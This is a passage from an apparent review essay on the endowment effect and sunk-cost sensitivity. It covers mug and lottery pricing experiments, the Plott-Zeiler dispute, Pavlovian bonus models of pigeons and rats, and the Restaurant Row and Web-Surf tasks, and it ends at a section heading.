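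The four markets produced 4, 1, 2 and 2 trades. The median owner wanted at least $5.25, while the median buyer would pay no more than $2.25 to $2.75. Markets for boxed pens produced slightly more trades, four or five out of a predicted 11. Trading did not trend upward over the four rounds for either good.

The tokens serve as a control because the students traded them under nearly the same rules as the goods. If the students had found the form confusing or trading too much bother, or had asked high and offered low out of habit, they should have traded too few tokens as well. Across the first four experiments in the series, they made 91% of the predicted trades in tokens and 31% in goods.

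Token markets with known values rule out confusion about the rules, but they leave caution about the good as a possible explanation for the gap between selling and buying prices. Students know a token's value to the cent, but they can't value a mug that precisely. Someone who is unsure what a mug is worth to her may play safe by asking a lot as a seller and offering little as a buyer, even if owning it doesn't make her value it more. *Value and Outcome Uncertainty as Explanations for the WTA vs WTP Disparity* reports a laboratory test of this in which the experimenters set the values. The gap generally grew with uncertainty, and an option to re-contract narrowed it when the uncertainty was about value.

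### Sellers, choosers and buyers

Trading could be low because owners will not sell or because buyers will not part with cash. To separate these explanations, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler added the choosers described earlier, who own no mug but face the same options as the sellers.

| Experiment | Median seller | Median chooser | Median buyer | Trades made | Trades predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
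| 77 students | $7.12 | $3.12 | $2.87 | 3 | 12.5 |
| 117 students, price tags left on the mugs | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 | 1 | 19 |

In the first experiment, sellers valued the good at $4.25 more than buyers did and $4.00 more than choosers did, so reluctance to spend money accounted for only $0.25 of the gap between sellers and buyers. In the second, it accounted for $1.50 of a $5.00 gap, so it is not always negligible, but reluctance to sell still accounted for more.

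The same three researchers also tested face-to-face bargaining. In each of 35 pairs of students, the winner of a simple game received a chocolate bar, and the loser received a ticket worth $3 to the loser and $5 to the winner. With no time limit, 29 pairs agreed on a price for the ticket. They then bargained over the chocolate, after the losers had gained an average of $3.90 in cash. Only seven bars were sold, compared with a prediction of 17.5. This shows that undertrading does not depend on forms and lists of prices. It is weaker evidence about ownership alone, because the owners had won their chocolate and may have been attached to it as a prize.

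### How misunderstanding can create a gap

In a market, what people write on their forms helps determine the price, so a student might think she could gain by exaggerating. Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler therefore ran one experiment with a random price, using the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak method. A seller says which prices she would accept, and then the experimenter draws a price. If she said she would accept that price, she sells the mug for it. Otherwise she keeps the mug. Buyers follow the same procedure in reverse.

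The method is incentive-compatible, meaning that each person does best by stating her true value. Suppose a mug is worth $5 to its owner. If she asks for $7 and the draw is $6, she keeps a $5 mug when she could have had $6. If she asks for $3 and the draw is $4, she sells a $5 mug for $4. Lying cannot raise the price she gets, because the draw does not depend on her answer. A buyer likewise risks missing a bargain if she understates her value and paying too much if she overstates it.

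The result was much the same when 59 students faced random prices instead of a market. The median seller wanted $5.75 and the median buyer offered $2.25. Their answers would have produced six trades, compared with the 14.5 expected.

But the method works only if people understand it, and it resembles ordinary haggling closely enough to mislead them. When you sell a used car, a high asking price can get you more money. If everyone in an experiment values a mug at exactly $5, but owners ask for $7 out of habit and buyers offer $3, selling prices will be more than double buying prices even though owning the mug has not changed how much anyone values it.

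Such mistakes are common. In *Misconceptions and Game Form Recognition* (2014), Cason and Plott used a simple experiment to measure a preference they already knew, and it gave the wrong result because people made mistakes. Before his earlier chocolate-and-money experiment, Knetsch gave students a hypothetical ticket worth $2.50 and asked for the lowest whole-dollar price they would accept. The right answer is $3, since $2 is less than the ticket is worth. In four groups, more than a quarter of the students got it wrong, and he went no further with those groups.

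He also recorded that, in the groups that continued, 14 of 80 students answered wrongly and 11 of those asked for too little. If those 11 had made the same mistake with chocolate, they would have narrowed the gap. Confusion about the method can therefore raise or lower selling prices, so a critic has to show that less confusion means a smaller gap, not just that people were confused.

### The dispute over procedures

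In 2005 Charles Plott and Kathryn Zeiler combined the precautions against misunderstanding that earlier experimenters had used separately. Participants heard worked examples of why it was in their interest to state their true value, asked questions, and practised by buying and selling lotteries for real money. After this training, owners of mugs did not ask for significantly more than buyers offered. *Endowment Effect Theory, Subject Misconceptions and Enhancement Effect Theory* (Plott and Zeiler, 2010) argues that, for goods such as mugs, experimenters can make the gap between asking prices and offers appear or disappear by changing the procedure.

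In 2007 they reported a similar result for swaps like Knetsch's. The reluctance to trade disappeared when they changed the procedures. Among other changes, they made it plain that chance had decided who received which good, and they let people choose in private. The reluctance came back under the traditional procedures. An experimenter who presents a mug as a gift may lead the recipient to think that it is the better item, or that returning it would be impolite. Either belief would stop trades without changing how much she likes mugs.

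In *The Willingness to Pay—Willingness to Accept Gap*, Isoni, Loomes and Sugden (2011) replied that Plott and Zeiler's finding of no gap held for mugs but not for lotteries. Plott and Zeiler's practice rounds, which their 2005 article had not analysed, showed a significant and persistent gap for lotteries. Isoni and colleagues ran the same procedure and also found no gap for mugs but a clear gap for lotteries. If training removes a misunderstanding about how to name a price, it is odd that the same people still name different buying and selling prices for a lottery ticket.

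Plott and Zeiler answered that the lottery rounds were the training, so nothing had prepared people for them, and that both sets of lottery data contain signs of confusion. Some of the lotteries paid a fixed sum for certain, so they had a correct price. About 23% of the prices for these were wrong in Isoni and colleagues' experiment, compared with about 3% in Plott and Zeiler's. For the risky lotteries, 7.3% of the selling prices in Isoni and colleagues' experiment were at or above the highest possible prize, and 14% of the buying prices were at or below the lowest. Plott and Zeiler suggest that being asked to sell makes people expect the good outcome, while being asked to buy makes them expect the bad one, so owners and buyers are effectively pricing different lotteries.

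The extreme answers make up about 9% of all selling prices and 18% of buying prices, so it isn't clear how much of the gap they explain. The high error rate is also a problem for Plott and Zeiler. If so many of Isoni and colleagues' participants misunderstood the method yet showed no gap for mugs, perhaps better understanding is not what removed the gap. Plott and Zeiler could reply that participants made these errors early and had learned the method by the time they priced mugs. Errors were indeed much rarer in the later lotteries, but it is also harder to give a plainly wrong answer about a risky lottery than about a sure 20 pence.

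Something else in the procedure may have closed the gap. Isoni and colleagues suggest that people who have just received a fee for turning up may spend it more freely than their own money, which would raise buying prices. Plott and Zeiler respond that Isoni and colleagues did not run the obvious test, which is to add a fee to the original mug experiment and see whether the gap disappears. A second suggestion is that the procedure emphasized buying and selling less and placed the mug differently, so owners did not feel they were losing anything.

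Plott and Zeiler attack the theory that a person's preferences have a kink at whatever she owns, so that she loses more by giving up a unit than she would gain by getting one. They are open to what they call enhancement, the idea that acquiring and having a good gives it special features that the owner values. An owner could then still value her mug more because of how she came to have it. Enhancement would count against one explanation of the endowment effect, but it would hardly show that owners value mugs no more than other people do.

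Attempts to replicate the absence of a mug gap have had mixed results. One other team reproduced it, but Fehr, Hakimov and Kübler (2015), in *The willingness to pay–willingness to accept gap*, did not. It is therefore unsafe to say either that training abolishes the gap or that the gap survives all training. A good next experiment would keep the training and vary only how strongly people feel that the mug is theirs. If the gap returned with the feeling of ownership, confusion about prices could not be the cause.

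### Market experience

Repeated trading might narrow the gap between selling and buying prices, even though training does not. Two studies from 1987 reported that the gap shrank with experience, but Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler looked at how much remained. In one, Coursey and colleagues sold people the right to avoid tasting a bitter liquid, and paid others to taste it. By the final round the difference was no longer statistically significant, though the median selling price was still 2.6 times the median buying price. In the other, Brookshire and Coursey asked people to put prices on trees in a park. The ratio of average selling to average buying prices fell from 77 in a hypothetical survey to 6.1 in the first auction that could be binding, then only to 5.6 in the last. Most of the fall came from replacing hypothetical answers with real ones, and very little came from practice.

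In Shogren and colleagues' candy auctions, the gap between buying and selling prices shrank from 11 cents to 3. This seems to be better evidence of learning, though people in repeated auctions may simply move towards the prices they see from earlier rounds. If the winner of a buying auction pays the second-highest bid, that price is above what most bidders offered, so bidders who follow it will raise their offers. In a selling auction, the lowest offers set the price, so sellers who follow it will lower theirs. Buying and selling prices will then converge even if nobody has learned anything about their own preferences.

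In a study published in 2003, the economist John List gave professional dealers and ordinary collectors at a sports-card show one of two pieces of memorabilia of similar value, then offered to swap it for the other. The dealers traded about 45% of the time, close to the one half that theory predicts. The collectors traded less than a quarter of the time, though those with more trading experience behaved more like the dealers.

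This comparison has two possible problems. First, dealers hold memorabilia to resell it, and Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler never expected an endowment effect for goods held for resale. List addressed this in 2004 by using mugs and chocolate bars, and the dealers again traded about as often as standard theory predicts. Second, people who find it easy to part with things may be more likely to become dealers. List later induced a random group of collectors to trade more and reported that the experience weakened their reluctance to trade.

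These results are hard to reconcile with the Cornell markets, where four rounds of trading did not change the effect. One difference is that a dealer may have made thousands of trades, while the students had made a handful. List (2020), in a retrospective also titled *Experimental tests of the endowment effect and the Coase theorem*, concludes that later evidence has supported some of the original findings and refuted others. It seems that long experience of trading can make the effect small, but that a few rounds in a classroom usually do not.

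### Price ratios for different goods

Selling prices exceed buying prices for a wide range of goods, and the average ratio of selling price to buying price in Horowitz's review is about 7. This is much higher than the ratio of about 2 in the mug markets, mainly because the review also covers public goods such as wildlife habitats. The average is about 10 for public and other non-market goods, about 3 for ordinary private goods and about 2 for lotteries.

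Causes other than ownership can raise the ratio, so a ratio of 10 does not show that ownership has a very strong effect. Knetsch cites a 1974 survey in which hunters said they would pay an average of $247 to prevent the loss of a duck habitat, but would want $1,044 to accept it. The survey did not give hunters a habitat and test whether they grew attached to it. They could not buy a replacement, and Hanemann's substitution effect predicts a gap in such cases. Some may also have thought it wrong to take money for destroying a habitat, or have known that their answers were not binding. The average ratios are highest for public goods and lowest for lotteries, which is roughly the order one would expect if several of these causes contributed.

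The lower ratios are harder to explain in the standard way. Money is an excellent substitute for a lottery over small sums, and the income effect is negligible. A ratio of 2 for such a lottery must have another cause, which could be uncertainty, ownership or confusion about the method.

### Do the same people show a gap and loss aversion?

Most of these experiments compare the average price owners ask for a good with the average price non-owners would pay. A researcher who asks the same people for both prices can also measure how the two are correlated. If everyone has one underlying value for a good and ownership doubles it, the people who would pay the most should also ask for the most, and the two prices would be perfectly correlated however large the gap between them.

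*Willingness to Accept, Willingness to Pay, and Loss Aversion* (Chapman, Dean and colleagues, 2023) reports four representative surveys of 4,000 American adults, who priced lotteries with real money at stake. Selling prices exceeded buying prices, as usual, but the two were weakly correlated at best, and the gap between them had little relation to people's loss aversion in risky choices. An earlier version with 3,000 adults, *Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept are Probably Less Correlated Than You Think*, reports a slightly negative correlation. The team also pooled published experiments with university students and found a correlation of about 0.15 to 0.2, similar to that among the high-IQ participants in their own survey.

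Careless answers are unlikely to fully explain the weak correlation between selling and buying prices, because each price was fairly stable when the researchers measured it again, and each was closely related to different measures of risk aversion. People seem to have fairly settled ways of pricing a lottery as a seller and as a buyer, but their price in one role does little to predict their price in the other. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that ownership adds a similar amount to everyone's underlying value. The amount would have to vary so much between people that it obscured the underlying value.

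The missing link with loss aversion also casts doubt on the usual explanation of the gap, and the sample is large enough that the result is unlikely to be due to chance. But the result may not apply to mugs, since a person who hates losing a bet may not mind giving up a mug. People also differ in how much they like mugs, and someone who never drinks coffee will probably name a low price whether she is buying or selling. Everyone likes money, so differences in lottery prices depend much more on how people treat risk.

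### What can be put down to ownership?

For duck habitats and park trees, the evidence shows only that people name higher prices when selling than when buying. The same is true of lotteries. The gap appears in a large, representative sample, but people may bring different habits or expectations to the two questions, and comparing only sellers with buyers cannot rule that out.

The evidence that ownership itself matters comes from Knetsch's swaps and the comparison of sellers with choosers, and each helps rule out an alternative explanation for the other. People who barely care which good they get could refuse a swap out of politeness or inertia, but that wouldn't lead sellers to value a mug at $7 when choosers value it at $3. A habit of asking for high prices could produce that $4 difference, but it can't explain why people refuse to swap a mug for chocolate, since a swap has no price. Together,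 the two results make it likely that owning a mug makes people less willing to part with it. They don't give a reliable size for the effect, because Plott and Zeiler eliminated both the price gap and the reluctance to swap while people still owned their mugs.

Even where the endowment effect appears, owners may not like what they own any more than other people do. Kahneman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Loewenstein and Kahneman gave pens to half of a class of 63 students and tokens for an unspecified gift to the rest. All the students ranked six possible gifts by attractiveness, then chose between a pen and two chocolate bars. The pen owners did not rate pens as more attractive than the other students did, but 56% of them chose the pen, compared with 24% of the others. Ownership seems to have affected what the students were willing to give up more than how much they liked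 it. However, the class was small and the rankings were coarse, so the experiment could have missed a slight rise in liking.

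## How could an instinctual system add value to an option?

The pen experiment suggests that ownership can change what people do without changing how much they say they like something. This is possible in the framework of Redish and colleagues, where the brain has several systems for selecting actions that can value the same thing differently. For example, rats will press a lever much more for cocaine than for the sweetener saccharin, but many of the same rats take the saccharin when they have to pick one. Redish and colleagues think that the repeated pressing relies on habit and the choice on deliberation.

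### Reflexes, instincts, plans and habits

A coffee drinker might use four kinds of process in a day. She jerks her hand away from a scalding cup by reflex. Instinct draws her towards the counter when she smells coffee from a café. She uses the procedural system to make her morning coffee without thinking about the steps. She deliberates about whether an espresso machine would pay for itself.

Allen, Kizilcec and Redish (2024), in *A mechanistic model of trust based on neural information processing*, explain how the last three systems store different information, which limits what each can do.

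| System | What it represents | What it learns | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexes | A stimulus wired to a response | Little beyond changes in sensitivity | Respond very fast in a fixed way |
| Instinctual | Situations that call for certain inborn actions | Which cues signal those situations | Release an action from a limited set |
| Deliberative | A map of causes and effects | What leads to what | Imagine and evaluate the results of an action, even a new one |
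| Procedural | Familiar situations and practised sequences of actions | Both of these, through repetition | Run a sequence quickly and precisely |

Deliberation involves imagining outcomes one at a time and following each chain of events to its end before starting another, so it is slow and its conclusions can depend on which possibilities come up first. The procedural system learns values from past experience, so it can keep releasing a practised sequence of actions after the reward has lost its value. The instinctual system can attach an old action to a new cue, but it cannot invent an action or imagine an outcome.

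Daniel Kahneman popularised a simpler division between a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, reasoning System 2. In *Why economists need to know the neuroscience*, Redish objects that System 1 lumps instinct and habit together, along with perception, attention and motor control. He thinks instinct differs from habit at least as much as either differs from deliberation.

In the mug experiments, a student who received a mug ten minutes ago has had no time to form a habit of keeping it, because habits take many repetitions. She may have a general habit of asking high prices, but if she is attached to this particular mug, instinct is a more likely explanation than habit. Deliberation could also explain the attachment. Redish and colleagues stress that deliberation depends on memory and experience, and that it is not rational in the economist's sense.

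They also list as an open question how the brain selects an action when the systems disagree. This leaves a gap in any instinctual account of prices. Grasping a mug could be an inborn action, but writing "$7" on a form is not, so the instinctual system would have to influence the deliberation that produces the number. This is possible, since Redish and colleagues cite evidence that Pavlovian evaluations affect how people search through possible plans.

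### What the 2024 paper claims

Redish and colleagues link instinct to the sunk cost and endowment effects in a few sentences, some worded more strongly than others. When they discuss added utility, they report a common modelling practice and a proposal that this added utility underlies both effects, as well as a behaviour called sign tracking. Most of the papers they cite in support of the proposal for the two effects are by members of their own team.

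They are firmer about sunk costs, writing that mice's sensitivity to time already spent "depends on the neural circuits" of the instinctual system. For the endowment effect, they offer only the analogy that animals come to prefer places where good things have happened to them, which "may be analogous to the endowment effect seen in humans". A few lines later, they write that their model "specifically identifies the mechanisms" behind the endowment effect. A possible analogy does not identify a mechanism, so their cautious wording better reflects the evidence.

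The paper gives no equation for either effect and does not specify what would make the added value larger or smaller. It cites *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will* (Dayan, Niv and colleagues, 2006) for the idea of added utility. That paper does give equations, for a model of animals that act against their own interests.

### Pigeons that lose food by pecking

In 1968 Brown and Jenkins lit up a key, a small disc that a pigeon can peck, each time they delivered food. The pigeons began to approach and peck the key, even though the food arrived whatever they did. This is an example of sign tracking, in which an animal treats the signal for a reward somewhat like the reward itself.

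A year later Williams and Williams changed the rule so that pecking the lit key cancelled the food on that trial. The birds pecked less often but did not stop, so they got less food than they could have. They cannot have learned to peck from reward under this rule, because no peck produced food.

Dayan and colleagues model this as a competition between what the bird has learned about its actions and an inborn tendency to peck at signals of food. Let N stand for not pecking and G for pecking. The probability that the bird does not peck is

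p(N) = σ(μ[(1 − ω)(q(N) − q(G)) − ωv])

- q(N) and q(G) are the average rewards that the bird has learned to expect from not pecking and from pecking. With one unit of food at stake, they approach 1 and 0.
- v is the average reward on a trial whatever the bird does, so it measures how strongly the lit key predicts food.
- ω (omega) is the weight of the Pavlovian influence, from 0 for none to 1 for complete control.
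- μ (mu) measures how consistently the bird picks the action with the higher score.
- σ (sigma) is the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which turns any number into a probability. It turns 0 into one half.

The bird learns v by small corrections. After each trial, v moves a fraction η (eta) of the way towards the reward *r* that the bird has just received:

v(t + 1) = v(t) + η(r(t) − v(t))

It learns q(N) and q(G) by the same rule, but updates each only after taking that action.

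The formula for p(N) comes from giving each action a score. The score for not pecking is (1 − ω)(q(N) − v), and the score for pecking is (1 − ω)(q(G) − v) + ωv. The term ωv is the Pavlovian bonus, which only pecking receives.

Suppose μ is 5. With no Pavlovian influence, a bird that has finished learning holds back on 99% of trials. With ω at 0.2 it holds back on about 95%. With ω at 0.8 it holds back on only about 38% and so loses most of its food. It still holds back on some trials because each lost meal lowers v, and a key that rarely predicts food attracts the bird less. The model therefore reproduces Williams and Williams's finding that pecking decreased but did not stop.

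The model adds the bonus to an action, pecking, and not to the food. If the food became more valuable, the pigeon would have more reason to hold back, because holding back is how it gets fed. Dayan and colleagues argue that the Pavlovian system and the systems that learn from reward can share the same goals but direct different actions towards those goals. The phrase "additional utility to simple outcomes" therefore fits the model only loosely. It would fit better if contact with the key counted as an outcome that the bird values for itself, and the arithmetic for a single choice would be the same. But a bird that valued contact in this way should also plan ahead to get it, which a bias towards pecking does not require.

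The behavior of other animals in the paper is closer to the endowment effect. The animal trainers Keller and Marian Breland reported in 1961 that animals could learn to drop an object down a chute for food, but later had trouble letting go of it. An inborn response to food had apparently spread to the object that predicted it. The resemblance to a student who will not sell her mug is suggestive, but there are two differences. The animals' trouble developed with training, while the student's reluctance appears within minutes, and her mug does not predict food.

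### Goods within reach

Distance from a reward seems to affect how strongly the inborn tendency to approach it competes with better plans. Dayan and colleagues cite Wolfgang Köhler's observations of dogs that could see food on the other side of a curved fence. A dog released far away ran around the fence and ate the food, but one released close to the food ran straight at it and got stuck at the fence.

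In *Pavlovian Processes in Consumer Choice*, Bushong, King and colleagues (2010) tested whether having a good within reach similarly raises people's bids. Participants bid for items by the random-price method that Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler had used for mugs. One group read the name of each item, a second saw a photograph and a third had the item in front of them. Bids for real snacks were 61% higher than for the same snacks shown as words or pictures. The smell of the food might have caused this, so the team repeated the test with trinkets from the university bookstore, and bids for the real items were still 41% higher.

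According to Caltech, where the team worked, words and photographs produced similar bids, which surprised the researchers. That result counts against the idea that people simply bid more when they have more information, since a photograph gives more information than a name. The team then put a plexiglass barrier between the bidder and the item, and bids fell to the level for words and photographs. Antonio Rangel, one of the researchers, explained that an appetising item activates motor programs for reaching and consuming it, and that these are more likely to operate when contact is possible.

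In *The real deal*, Romero, Compton and colleagues (2017) found weaknesses in this design. The experimenters tested the word and picture groups six to twelve people at a time, but met people in the real-item group one-on-one, which could have raised that group's bids. The barrier experiment had no comparison group, so the people behind the plexiglass may just have been people who tend to bid less.

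Romero and colleagues ran a closer comparison with 30 hungry students, who each had $3 to bid on 60 snacks. Half of the snacks appeared as real food on a turntable and half as photographs, in random order. The photographs matched the real snacks in apparent size, distance and background, and glasses controlled how long the students saw each one. The students bid 6.62% more for the real food. Seeing both formats may have encouraged them to bid consistently, but the matched design still makes 7% a more credible estimate than 61%. Physical presence seems to have a small effect, but the evidence that this effect comes from an urge to reach out depends mainly on the barrier experiment.

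These experiments tested only buyers. They show that people will pay more for a good that is in front of them, which by itself would narrow the gap between buying and selling prices.

### From a favourite place to a mug

Redish and colleagues use conditioned place preference to connect presence to ownership. If a rat repeatedly receives a drug in one of two compartments, it will later spend more time there even when no drug is available. One can model this by adding value to the place, which was merely present when the rat received the drug.

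In the analogy, the mug corresponds to the compartment. The owner's experience with the mug adds value to it, so she resists giving it up. Redish and colleagues therefore predict that the endowment effect depends on immediate, concrete experience.

The analogy's weak point is that a rat does not own its compartment. Place preference shows that animals come to favour whatever accompanied a good experience, and the same would apply to someone who had enjoyed drinking from a borrowed mug. The student in a mug experiment may also have had no rewarding experience with her mug beyond receiving it. The analogy therefore supports an effect of experience, and it supports an effect of ownership only if owners usually have more or better experience of the good than buyers do.

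Redish's slides argue more briefly that Pavlovian systems have access only to immediate rewards and so give "excess valuation to immediate options". This explains why a child struggles to leave a marshmallow uneaten, but not why a seller would ask more for a mug than a buyer would pay when the mug is equally close to both.

### Does a bonus produce a sunk-cost effect?

Whether added value can produce sunk-cost sensitivity depends on what the value responds to. Suppose two animals are waiting for the same food. Both hear the same cue and have 10 seconds left, and they differ only in that one has already waited 5 seconds and the other 15. If continuing is worth 8 and leaving for another feeding site is worth 9, both should leave.

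| | Waited 5 seconds | Waited 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Value of leaving | 9 | 9 |
| Continuing, no bonus | 8 | 8 |
| Continuing, bonus of 0.1 per second waited | 8.5 | 9.5 |
| Continuing, bonus of 2 for this cue with 10 seconds left | 10 | 10 |

A bonus that grows with time waited makes the second animal stay while the first leaves, which meets the strict definition of sunk-cost sensitivity. The bonus of 2 makes both animals stay, which is a mistake, but not one caused by past waiting. If that bonus were 0.5, both would leave. A bonus that depends only on the present cue and the time remaining can't make the two animals behave differently.

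The model of Dayan and colleagues has a bonus of the second kind. It depends on v, which tracks the reward that follows a given situation. Treating "5 seconds waited" and "15 seconds waited" as separate situations would not make the bonus grow with time waited, because the same food follows both after the same remaining delay, so the animal would learn the same v for each. The model explains why an animal might wait too long for food, but not why having already waited would make it wait longer.

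The hypothesis therefore needs a further assumption about how the past affects the bonus. Perhaps each second near a signal for food strengthens the pull towards it. Or the weight ω could rise once an animal has begun to pursue a reward. Dayan and colleagues do allow ω to change, but through evolution and experience of how well Pavlovian responses work in an environment, and neither would alter it within 15 seconds. Growing hunger would not work as an explanation, because it would make the food itself more valuable and so change the future consequences.

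An experimenter also has to keep the time remaining constant. Animals that have waited longer usually have less time left to wait, so any value added by being close to the reward would look just like a sunk-cost effect.

### Does a bonus produce a price gap?

The same kind of check works for the endowment effect. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a mug is worth 4 to everyone and that instinct can add 2. Income effects are small enough to ignore.

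| | Seller's price | Buyer's price | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Bonus for holding the mug, only the seller holds it | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Bonus for holding the mug, both have held one | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Bonus for having the mug in view and in reach of both | 6 | 6 | 0 |

Only a bonus for holding the mug creates a gap between selling and buying prices, and only when the seller holds it. Experiments have usually been set up this way, so they have tended to mix up owning a good with holding it.

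Reb and Connolly (2007), in *Possession, feelings of ownership and the endowment effect*, separated possession from ownership in experiments with students in Singapore. Some students had a chocolate bar on their desks during an unrelated task, while others only saw one afterwards. Half of each group then learned they owned a bar and could exchange it for money. The other half learned they could choose between a bar and money. A second experiment used university mugs, assigned students to conditions individually and gave them the mug for only a minute or two. The figures are the average values the students placed on the good, in Singapore dollars.

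| | Had it in their possession | Did not | Owned it | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate bar (99 students) | 1.72 | 1.35 | 1.60 | 1.47 |
| Mug (96 students) | 3.84 | 3.00 | 3.58 | 3.30 |

Possession had a significant effect in both experiments and ownership did not, which is what we would expect if holding an item adds a bonus to its value. However, ownership also raised the average value both times, by about a third as much as possession did, and a real effect that small could easily fail to reach significance in samples of this size.

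The result also does not favour instinct over loss aversion. Students who had the item in front of them felt more strongly that it was theirs, even if they did not own it, and Reb and Connolly conclude that this feeling makes giving it up seem like a loss. They also tried to check whether handling a good simply teaches people about it. Students with the item did not report significantly more information about it, though for mugs the difference was close to significant.

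If holding a good adds value, it should add value for buyers too. Raeva-Beri and Jansson-Boyd (2025), in *What Makes Buyers Willing to Pay More?*, asked students what they would pay for a pen, and analysed the answers of 55. Those with an ordinary soft-grip pen would pay £0.82 on average when they could only look at it and £1.15 when they could pick it up. For a pen with a scratchy Velcro grip, touching made no significant difference. Contact alone is evidently not enough to add value, and students who handled the soft-grip pen may have offered more because they had learned that the grip was comfortable.

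Raeva-Beri and Jansson-Boyd also note that Plott and Zeiler's 2005 experiment gave mugs to buyers as well as sellers, which may help explain the dispute over its training. On the holding account, that alone could have closed the gap. Koh and Wong (2011) kept the precautions against misunderstanding but gave mugs only to the sellers, and the gap returned. However, they also described the sale as a loss and removed suggested values from the training, so one cannot attribute the difference to holding alone.

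Another difficulty for the holding account is that buyers can think ahead. If having a mug makes it worth 6 to its owner, a buyer who knows this should pay 6 for it now, and the gap disappears. So either buyers fail to foresee the bonus, or the bonus affects their choices only while they hold the mug and gives them no lasting benefit. The second reading is closer to the pigeon model, where the bonus affects what the bird does without making its food any better. Some evidence supports the first. In a 1995 experiment by Loewenstein and Adler, which Raeva-Beri and Jansson-Boyd recount, people looked at a mug and predicted the price they would want for it if it were theirs. Once they had it, they wanted substantially more than they had predicted.

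A fixed bonus of 2 also fits badly with the weak correlation that Chapman and colleagues found between selling and buying prices for lotteries. Either the bonus differs greatly between people, or buying and selling engage different systems. Redish and colleagues suggest the latter kind of explanation for rats that work for cocaine but choose saccharin.

### What the hypothesis predicts

With these additions, the hypothesis makes predictions that experiments can test:

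- When the reward, the cue and the time remaining are the same, an animal that has waited longer should be less likely to quit. Several rival explanations predict this too, so a failure would hurt the hypothesis more than a success would help it.
- Waiting should count only once the animal has begun to pursue the reward. Redish's slides describe sunk costs as starting to accrue "after investment in a choice", so time spent considering an offer should have no such effect.
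- Changing activity in the nucleus accumbens shell, or in its inputs from the amygdala, should change how much past waiting matters. It should do so without changing how much the animal wants the reward when it has not yet waited.
- Letting buyers hold the good should narrow the price gap, and so should putting an owner's mug behind a barrier while she still owns it. Loss aversion in its simplest form predicts no change in the second case, since she would lose the same mug by selling it.
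- Imagining a good should have much less effect than handling it. Raeva-Beri and Jansson-Boyd cite studies in which imagining touch did raise people's valuations. Deliberation could produce that result, but it means that sensitivity to touch is not by itself a sign of instinct.
- Goods that nobody can hold should show no instinctual gap. People ask about twice as much to sell a lottery as they would pay for it, and that gap would need another cause.
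- Pavlovian influence should be stronger when people act from habit than when they deliberate. Dayan and colleagues expect this because deliberation makes the cost of an inborn response explicit, and so easier to avoid.
- If one system causes both effects, people who are especially reluctant to part with a good in their hands should also tend to be especially reluctant to abandon a wait. Animals that are strong sign trackers should show more sensitivity to time already spent.

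## Do mice, rats and humans wait longer because they have already waited?

The instinctual hypothesis predicts that the longer an animal has waited for a reward, the less likely it is to give up, even when the remaining wait is the same. Until recently there was little reason to think animals behave this way. In *The sunk cost and concorde effects*, Arkes and Ayton (1999) argued that there was no unambiguous case of the sunk cost fallacy in "lower animals", and that young children choose more sensibly than adults in equivalent situations. Some researchers took this to mean that the effect depends on complicated reasoning that other species lack. If so, an old instinct that people share with mice is unlikely to be the cause.

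### Pigeons and rats before 2018

Animals that have invested more in something usually have less left to do, as in the studies of parental care. Navarro and Fantino (2005) separated the two in *The Sunk Cost Effect in Pigeons and Humans* by making the expected remaining work increase as the bird pecked. Each trial began with food probably only a few pecks away. If the food did not come soon, the bird probably had many more pecks to make, and it could peck another key to cancel the trial and start a new one.

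Suppose that half of the trials pay after 10 pecks and the other half after 100. A bird that has pecked 10 times without getting food has 90 pecks to go. If it starts a new trial instead, and always gives up after 10 unrewarded pecks, it will need 20 more pecks on average to get food.

The pigeons often carried on when they should have cancelled, but they did this most when no signal marked the increase in the requirement and when the increase was small. A bird that has not noticed the increase misjudges how many pecks remain, so it may persist without giving any weight to the pecks it has already made. In another of the experiments, a particular history of rewards also made pigeons persist through long requirements, and this too could happen without their giving weight to past pecks.

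*Sunk costs account for rats' decisions on an intertemporal foraging task* (Wikenheiser and Redish, 2012) reported the effect in rats that ran around a circular track with three feeders. The delay at each feeder stayed the same for a whole session. A later task had four feeders and random delays, and researchers also built a human version of it.

### Restaurant Row and Web-Surf

In Restaurant Row, a mouse or rat runs around a track past four feeding sites, or restaurants, each with its own flavour of pellet. It typically has an hour to collect its food for the day, so waiting at one restaurant leaves less time for the others. When it arrives at a restaurant, the pitch of a tone indicates how long it would have to wait for food, a random time from 1 to 30 seconds.

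In the version most relevant here, each restaurant has an offer zone and a wait zone. The animal first enters the offer zone, where the tone holds steady and the countdown has not started. It can skip the offer or accept it by entering the wait zone, where the tone falls in pitch as the countdown runs. It can still leave the wait zone early, but then it loses the offer.

Animals usually accept short delays and refuse long ones, and the delay at which they switch is called their threshold. An animal that likes chocolate more than banana has a higher threshold for chocolate.

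Web-Surf, the version for people, has the same structure. Participants have 30 minutes to collect four-second videos of kittens, dancing, landscapes and bicycle accidents. A download bar shows the delay and starts to shrink only after they accept. They can quit at any time while it shrinks, and they rate each video they watch from one to five stars.

Sweis, Abram and colleagues (2018) compared the three species in *Sensitivity to "sunk costs" in mice, rats, and humans*. They tested undergraduates on the Web-Surf task. They also tested 32 mice and 10 rats, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Both Mice and Men Struggle to Abandon Their Best-Laid Plans*.

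### Ten seconds to go

A mouse that accepts a 15-second offer and waits 5 seconds has 10 seconds left, and so does a mouse that accepts a 25-second offer for the same flavour and waits 15. If the second mouse is more likely to stay, its longer wait seems to be the reason.

For each combination of time spent and time left in the countdown, Sweis and colleagues calculated how often the subject stayed until the reward came. Mice, rats and people were all more likely to stay if they had already waited longer.

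Time spent in the offer zone had no such effect, though it used up the same limited session. An animal that hesitated for several seconds before accepting was no more likely to keep waiting than one that accepted immediately. Redish, one of the team, told Smithsonian magazine that each zone must therefore involve a different process. This fits the instinctual hypothesis, under which waiting should affect an animal's choice only once it has begun to pursue the reward.

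The subjects also seemed to enjoy rewards more when they had waited longer for them. After longer waits, people gave videos more five-star ratings, and rodents lingered longer at the feeder once they had their pellet. Sweis suggested that the subjects were justifying the wait to themselves. But people will wait longer for videos they expect to enjoy, so the higher ratings could reflect that preference instead.

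### The attrition objection

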